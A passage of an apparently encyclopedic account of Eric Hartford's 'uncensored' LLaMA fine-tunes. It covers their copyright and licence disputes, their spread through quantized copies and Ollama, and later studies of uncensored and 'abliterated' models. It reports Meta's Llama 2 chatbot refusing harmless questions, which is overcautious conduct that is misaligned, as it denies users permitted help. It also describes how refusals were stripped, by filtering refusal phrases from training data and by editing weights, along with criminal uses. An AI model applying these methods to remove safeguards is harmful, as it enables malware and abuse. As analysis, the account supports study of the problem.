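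Hartford also got into an argument about copyright over his 7B model. In the Hugging Face thread *Legal issue(s)*, a user complained that he had published Meta's intellectual property and couldn't legally distribute the model in that form. The complaint came within days of the release, before Delcos's *You're doing gods work son* (2023), a thread on the same model dated 8 May.

The complaint concerned Hartford's decision to upload the full model instead of a "delta", which contains the new model's parameters minus LLaMA's. A delta is useless on its own, but someone who already has LLaMA from Meta can add the two to recover the new model. Developers could therefore share their work without distributing LLaMA itself.

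Hartford replied that Meta would be sending takedown notices if it objected. He said he had meant to post a delta "out of respect, not legal obligation". After checking, he agreed that the user was right about the files, promised to convert them that day and thanked the user for the warning.

One of Hartford's supporters said that dozens or even hundreds of similar models on Hugging Face had drawn no complaint. He or she claimed that the user who had complained really objected to removing refusals, and accused that user of sending Hartford threatening emails. Another commenter insulted the user and brought up race. A Hugging Face staff member eventually closed the thread because of personal attacks and "escalations outside of this thread", and said that the company was still investigating the original complaint.

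Two other remarks, neither of them detailed, suggest that the conflict went beyond one thread. Lambert mentioned "some minor 4Chan harassment" of people who tried to block such models, referring to users of an anonymous message board. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the developer of Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored "recently got into trouble" for releasing it.

The complaint was correct about the files, whatever the user's motives, but the law was less clear. Commenters disagreed about whether Meta could claim copyright in LLaMA, and one argued that it couldn't because it had trained the model on pirated books. Even if Meta could, it was unclear whether a retrained model counts as a derivative of the original.

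The model's licence label was a plainer mistake. The page listed Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, although Hartford had told his readers on 29 March that LLaMA was "not licensed for commercial use". A company that trusted the label could have built a product on a model it had no permission to use. When someone asked for a correction, a person who was evidently Hartford apologised and promised to fix it, and the page now gives the licence as "other". A commenter recommended several less restricted alternatives to LLaMA. Hartford's later version of Falcon-40B avoided the problem because its base model's licence permitted commercial use.

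### The debate reaches the press

In July 2023 the New York Times ran a feature on unmoderated chatbots that quoted Hartford's line about ownership and control. The First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, summarised the fears in that month's coverage, including child pornography, hate and lies. It also reported a warning from the psychologist Gary Marcus that propagandists could easily retrain an uncensored chatbot to tell a particular story in endless variations. Marcus thought the number of lies could rise from thousands a day to billions.

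Propagandists can retrain any open model in this way, including one that refuses, so Marcus's warning applies to open weights in general, though Hartford's filtering would save them a step. The figure is also a guess, and it covers only how much text they could produce, not how many people would read or believe it.

*The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots*, an article on the conservative site Hot Air, focuses more on the users. It makes fun of the idea that guardrails violate a chatbot's free speech, since a chatbot can't take offence or suffer from censorship. The better free-speech argument, which the article misses, is about what people can read and write with the chatbot's help. But the article also raises a good question about responsibility. Hartford trained his model and probably has a good idea of what it can do, but other people who use it may not realise they need to check its answers.

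This is a problem for Hartford's position that users are responsible for how they use the models. Most people know roughly how a knife can hurt them, but it is much harder to notice when a fluent answer is wrong. A related point in GPT-4's rebuttal is that a compliant model isn't necessarily accurate. In 404 Media's test, for example, the 7B model partly accepted a racist premise. Hartford's model cards warn users that the models have no guardrails, but not about errors of this kind.

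## Uptake and later uncensored models

Hartford's warning about guardrails soon appeared on other people's pages, because those who copied his models often copied the model cards too. TheBloke's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored-GGML* (2023) went online on 22 May 2023, the same day as Hartford's original. *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored-Q5_1-GGML* (2023), by another Hugging Face user, TehVenom, went online one day after Hartford's 13B model.

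### Copies for home computers

Quantization let people run the models on computers with less memory. The 30B model takes up 65 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter, far more memory than most home computers have. TheBloke's Hugging Face card, *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML*, lists fourteen smaller versions. One of the 4-bit files takes up 18.3 GB and needs at most 20.8 GB of memory, and the smallest file needs 16.1 GB. Accuracy falls as the files shrink. TheBloke thought the 8-bit version was almost indistinguishable from the 16-bit one, but found it slow and didn't recommend it to most users.

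Hartford uploaded the 13B Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored at 32 bits per parameter, which made it larger than necessary. TheBloke released a 16-bit version, *Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored float16 HF*, and linked to 4-bit and 5-bit copies.

Ollama's program then let people download and start a model with a single command, without choosing among fourteen files. In a blog post of 1 August 2023, *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally*, the company called Hartford's essay "a great read" and offered three uncensored models: his 13B Wizard-Vicuna, Nous Hermes from the group Nous Research, and Llama 2 Uncensored, which two other developers had made.

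The post compares Llama 2 Uncensored with Meta's Llama 2 chatbot on five harmless questions. Meta's model declined all five, including a request for a "dangerously spicy" mayonnaise recipe and a question about which book says that God created the heavens and the earth. The uncensored model answered all five, though not always correctly. It listed aspirin and an antihistamine among the ingredients of Tylenol, whose only active ingredient is acetaminophen.

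These are good examples of the refusals Hartford objected to, but they don't isolate the effect of his filter. Meta trained its chatbot with RLHF, while the uncensored model's makers started from the base model and didn't use RLHF. Ollama also chose the questions.

### What the download counts show

By about May 2024, users had downloaded Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 54,400 times from Ollama. About ten months later, Ollama reported 185,800 downloads. WizardLM Uncensored had 53,500 downloads from Ollama around the end of 2024. Ollama labels it a Llama 2 model, so it is probably the version Hartford released in August 2023.

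Llama 2 Uncensored was much more popular than either WizardLM-Uncensored or Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored. Ollama's *llama2 uncensored:70b* page showed 413,800 pulls in early 2025, its *llama2-uncensored:70b-chat-q2_K* page showed 2.4 million in spring 2026, and Ollama had counted 2.6 million by June 2026.

Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-7B-Uncensored* had 454 likes on Hugging Face by early 2025, and the 13B version had 538 by mid-2024, according to QuixiAI. The 30B version, which fewer people could run, had only 139 in late 2024. A copy by TheBloke, *Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored-GPTQ* (2023), had 315 by autumn 2024.

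Recent downloads from Hartford's own pages are modest. In March 2026, QuixiAI's page for the 13B Wizard-Vicuna listed 1,366 downloads in a month. In August, the monthly figures were 270 for the 13B WizardLM on QuixiAI's page and 170 for the 30B on Cognitive Computations' page.

These figures don't measure the number of users, since reinstalling a model adds another pull and getting the file from a friend adds none. Hugging Face's monthly figures don't cover 2023, when interest was presumably highest, or people who used copies on other pages. The growth of Llama 2 Uncensored is also strange for a model almost three years old, though old tutorials, automatic installations and the growth of Ollama itself may explain much of it. Because people run these models on their own computers, the counts also don't show what they ask.

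### Who used Hartford's data

On its catalogue page, Ollama credits Llama 2 Uncensored to George Sung and Jarrad Hope and says that they used the process from Hartford's essay. However, they skipped the filtering step and trained on a file that Hartford had already filtered.

On the Hugging Face card for *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored*, Sung names his dataset and says that it came from Hartford's. He trained the model with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that also quantizes the base model during training, which took about 19 hours on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory. A folder in the model's repository is dated 19 July 2023, one day after Meta released Llama 2. Because Hartford's dataset was already available, Sung could start on an uncensored version of the new base model almost immediately.

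The connection is less well documented for the other "llama2 chat uncensored" models of that summer. PromptLayer's *llama2_70b_chat_uncensored* lists, for Hope's 70B version, a dataset with the same name as Hartford's file and a training time of about a week on one A100. The Hugging Face user digitalpipelines published 7B and 13B versions in August and a dataset of 34,600 rows. Sung's copy of Hartford's file has the same number of rows, so the digitalpipelines dataset is very probably the same data under a slightly different name.

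| Model | Maker | Dataset | Link to Hartford's filtered file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | George Sung | georgesung/wizard_vicuna_70k_unfiltered | Sung names it as his source |
| Llama 2 70B | Jarrad Hope | wizard_vicuna_70k_unfiltered | same name |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | digitalpipelines | probably wizard_vicuna_70k_uncensored | similar name, same number of rows |

The releases' clearest influence was on later uncensored models. The most popular of these got its training data from Hartford, and by early 2025 it had more than twice as many pulls as his own Wizard-Vicuna models.

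### Who used the method or the name

It is harder to tell how many people filtered new data because of Hartford. The best evidence comes from Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of how criminals use uncensored models. The researchers couldn't install and test every model on Hugging Face, so they relied on how models and datasets are related. A model trained on data without refusals, or derived from a model that rarely refuses, probably rarely refuses too. They labelled 2,436 models and 171 datasets, trained a program on the links between them, and applied it to 17,104 models, of which it classed 11,598 as uncensored.

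Their program also found 161 "de-aligned" datasets, from which refusals and moralizing had been removed. The researchers recovered eight filtering scripts used to make 12 of these datasets. All eight searched for phrases, as Hartford's did. The method was therefore in general use by 2025, but not everyone necessarily got it from him. He had adapted his script from one for Vicuna, and others could have done the same.

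Deleting refusals wasn't the most common approach. Among the models whose makers listed their training data, the researchers traced 183 to de-aligned datasets, which have refusals removed, and 454 to "toxic" datasets, which contain harmful material. The makers of the second group shared Hartford's aim of reducing refusals and often used his "uncensored" label, but his method doesn't add harmful material.

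The label "uncensored" has spread further. In its post, Ollama called Nous Hermes uncensored because it lacked "OpenAI censorship mechanisms". It described the model as a Llama 2 model trained on over 300,000 instructions and did not mention Hartford's data. Lin and colleagues use the word for any model without proper safeguards, including base models that nobody had modified to remove safeguards. One of these, GPT-J-6B, was on Hugging Face by March 2022, more than a year before Hartford's first release.

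That wide definition makes the study's largest numbers misleading. The "uncensored" model with almost 20 million downloads is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral AI. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of all downloads in the study, and none of the ten is Hartford's.

Elsewhere, the researchers name his WizardLM-7B-Uncensored as a prominent example of a model trained on uncensored data. WizardLM-13B-Uncensored ranks tenth by likes, with 585, and a model from his later Dolphin series ranks seventh, with 1,231. This shows that his models were well known, but the likes don't connect them to any crime.

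Lin and colleagues also ran the kind of refusal test that nobody had published for Hartford's models in 2023. They gave 55 harmful requests to 84 models their program had classed as uncensored and to 22 others. The uncensored models complied 69% of the time and the others 23%. Models trained on uncensored data complied with 78% of the requests, compared with 21% for the models they were based on.

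However, the scoring favours filtered models. The researchers counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 refusal phrases taken from the filtering scripts. A model trained on data without those phrases could refuse in different wording and still be counted as compliant. This flaw can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o also rated the uncensored models' answers as much more harmful, at 4.2 out of 5 against 1.9. But the 78% figure covers training on toxic data as well as on filtered data, so the effect of deleting refusals alone remains unclear.

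### Dolphin and the a16z grant

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) paid for the computing behind Hartford's Dolphin project, which 404 Media describes as an open version of Microsoft's Orca model. Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) announced the firm's programme on 30 August in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* and described the money as a grant, not an investment. Their examples of useful open-source work include "removing censorship from LLM outputs". According to Hartford, a16z had no control over Dolphin beyond deciding whether he should thank the firm publicly. The firm also gave a grant to TheBloke, whose acknowledgement still appears on arkonus's *WizardLM-7B-uncensored-GGUF*, a re-upload of one of TheBloke's copies.

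The announcement came after Hartford had released all the WizardLM and Wizard-Vicuna models, so those were not a16z projects. Hartford thanked a different sponsor, chirper.ai, on the Hugging Face card for one of the June models. Still, the grant shows that within four months a large investor was willing to support his weekend project publicly.

### From filtered data to edited weights

Later tools suppress refusals by editing a finished model's weights, without retraining it on filtered data. Hugging Face users call these edited models "abliterated". In July 2025, Lin and colleagues could identify only 548 of them, compared with 1,620 models trained on uncensored data. In May 2026, the US broadcaster NPR reported more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Researchers at a US counterterrorism centre found that abliterated models outnumbered those whose makers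 had removed the guardrails in other ways. The change can't be dated precisely because the two counts use different rules, but Hartford's method is clearly no longer the usual one.

The fullest account of this later period is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026. It draws on a search of Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. Hartford released his models in 2023, before the period searched, so the study measures what came after them and not how popular they were.

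GPT-5, a language model, sorted 17,727 search results from Hugging Face and identified 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, along with some merged models and datasets. These numbers are estimates, because no sample was checked by hand and GPT-5's error rate wasn't measured.

Developers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until an automatic weight-editing tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Filtering continued, however, and one developer who was already training on refusal-filtered data in January 2024 is still among the leading producers.

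A few accounts make most of the copies, as TheBloke did for Hartford's models. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, and one alone produced 36%. 10a Labs argues that with these copies available, deleting an original does little to make a model unavailable. This applies less generally than the average of 2.4 copies per original suggests, because about 1,800 of the copies are of one producer's 192 models, and some originals may have no copies. The argument is convincing for popular models, which matter most.

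### What people built with the models

10a Labs also found 1,643 GitHub applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. Dolphin appears in 499 of them (30%), more than any other family. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, whose catalogue lets a developer add Dolphin with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, before the surge in model production. Easy installation seems to have mattered more to developers than a choice of thousands of models.

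Hartford's largest measurable influence after 2023 came through his own later models, not all of which rely on filtering. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of Dolphin from him that combines further training with weight editing. Venice reports the model's refusal rate as 2.2%.

The study classes 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It calls the other 75% "ambiguous" and has no category for harmless ones, so even a tool for summarising documents gets that label. In the earlier study by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub projects and judged 14, or 6%, malicious. All 14 were for roleplay or storytelling that the researchers classed as "not safe for work", and one imitated Hitler. The later study covers more projects and a longer period, and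 cybercrime tools may have become more common in the meantime. But part of the difference probably comes from the definitions and from using GPT-5 instead of people to classify the applications, so the 25% figure deserves some caution.

Some of the malicious uses are clear. One GitHub user built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on a Dolphin model. Lin and colleagues found two Dolphin models running under other names on Muah.AI, an erotic roleplay service where users had shared prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service had begun to remove those prompts, but some users looked for ways around the rules. Hartford recommends that companies add their own safeguards when they put an open model into a product, but Muah.AI's safeguards were evidently not enough.

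Criminals didn't depend on Hartford's models, however. The sellers of WormGPT, a chatbot for cybercrime, said it ran on GPT-J-6B. Lin and colleagues found that 32 of 16,106 listings on three underground forums were about uncensored models. Some advertised products, and in others experienced users taught beginners to build their own.

### Hugging Face's policy

The 2023 complaint about Hartford's 7B model concerned copyright, but the present dispute is over whether uncensored models break Hugging Face's content policy. Lin and colleagues treat publishing such a model as a breach, and say that the company steps in only after users report a model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, describes the policy more narrowly, as a ban on models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious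 code. A model without refusals wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes.

On this reading, Hartford's 2023 models are probably allowed, since he offered them as general chatbots. Hugging Face still hosted several of them in 2026. In July of that year, it had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

The company doesn't seem to enforce even the narrower rule consistently. In early October it removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that a user had made and advertised for "offensive cyber". In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same user still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, and that other developers were openly advertising models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't answer when he asked why it had removed one model and left the rest. He thinks Nvidia's purchase of the company has made the matter more pressing.

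Uncensored models have also become far more capable. Hartford's 13B Wizard-Vicuna solved fewer than one in ten of the school mathematics problems in its leaderboard test. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with all of a separate set of harmful requests after its safety restrictions were removed.

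Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone is a different matter. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a weight-editing tool, replied that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the groundwork for weight editing, said he felt "a bit torn".
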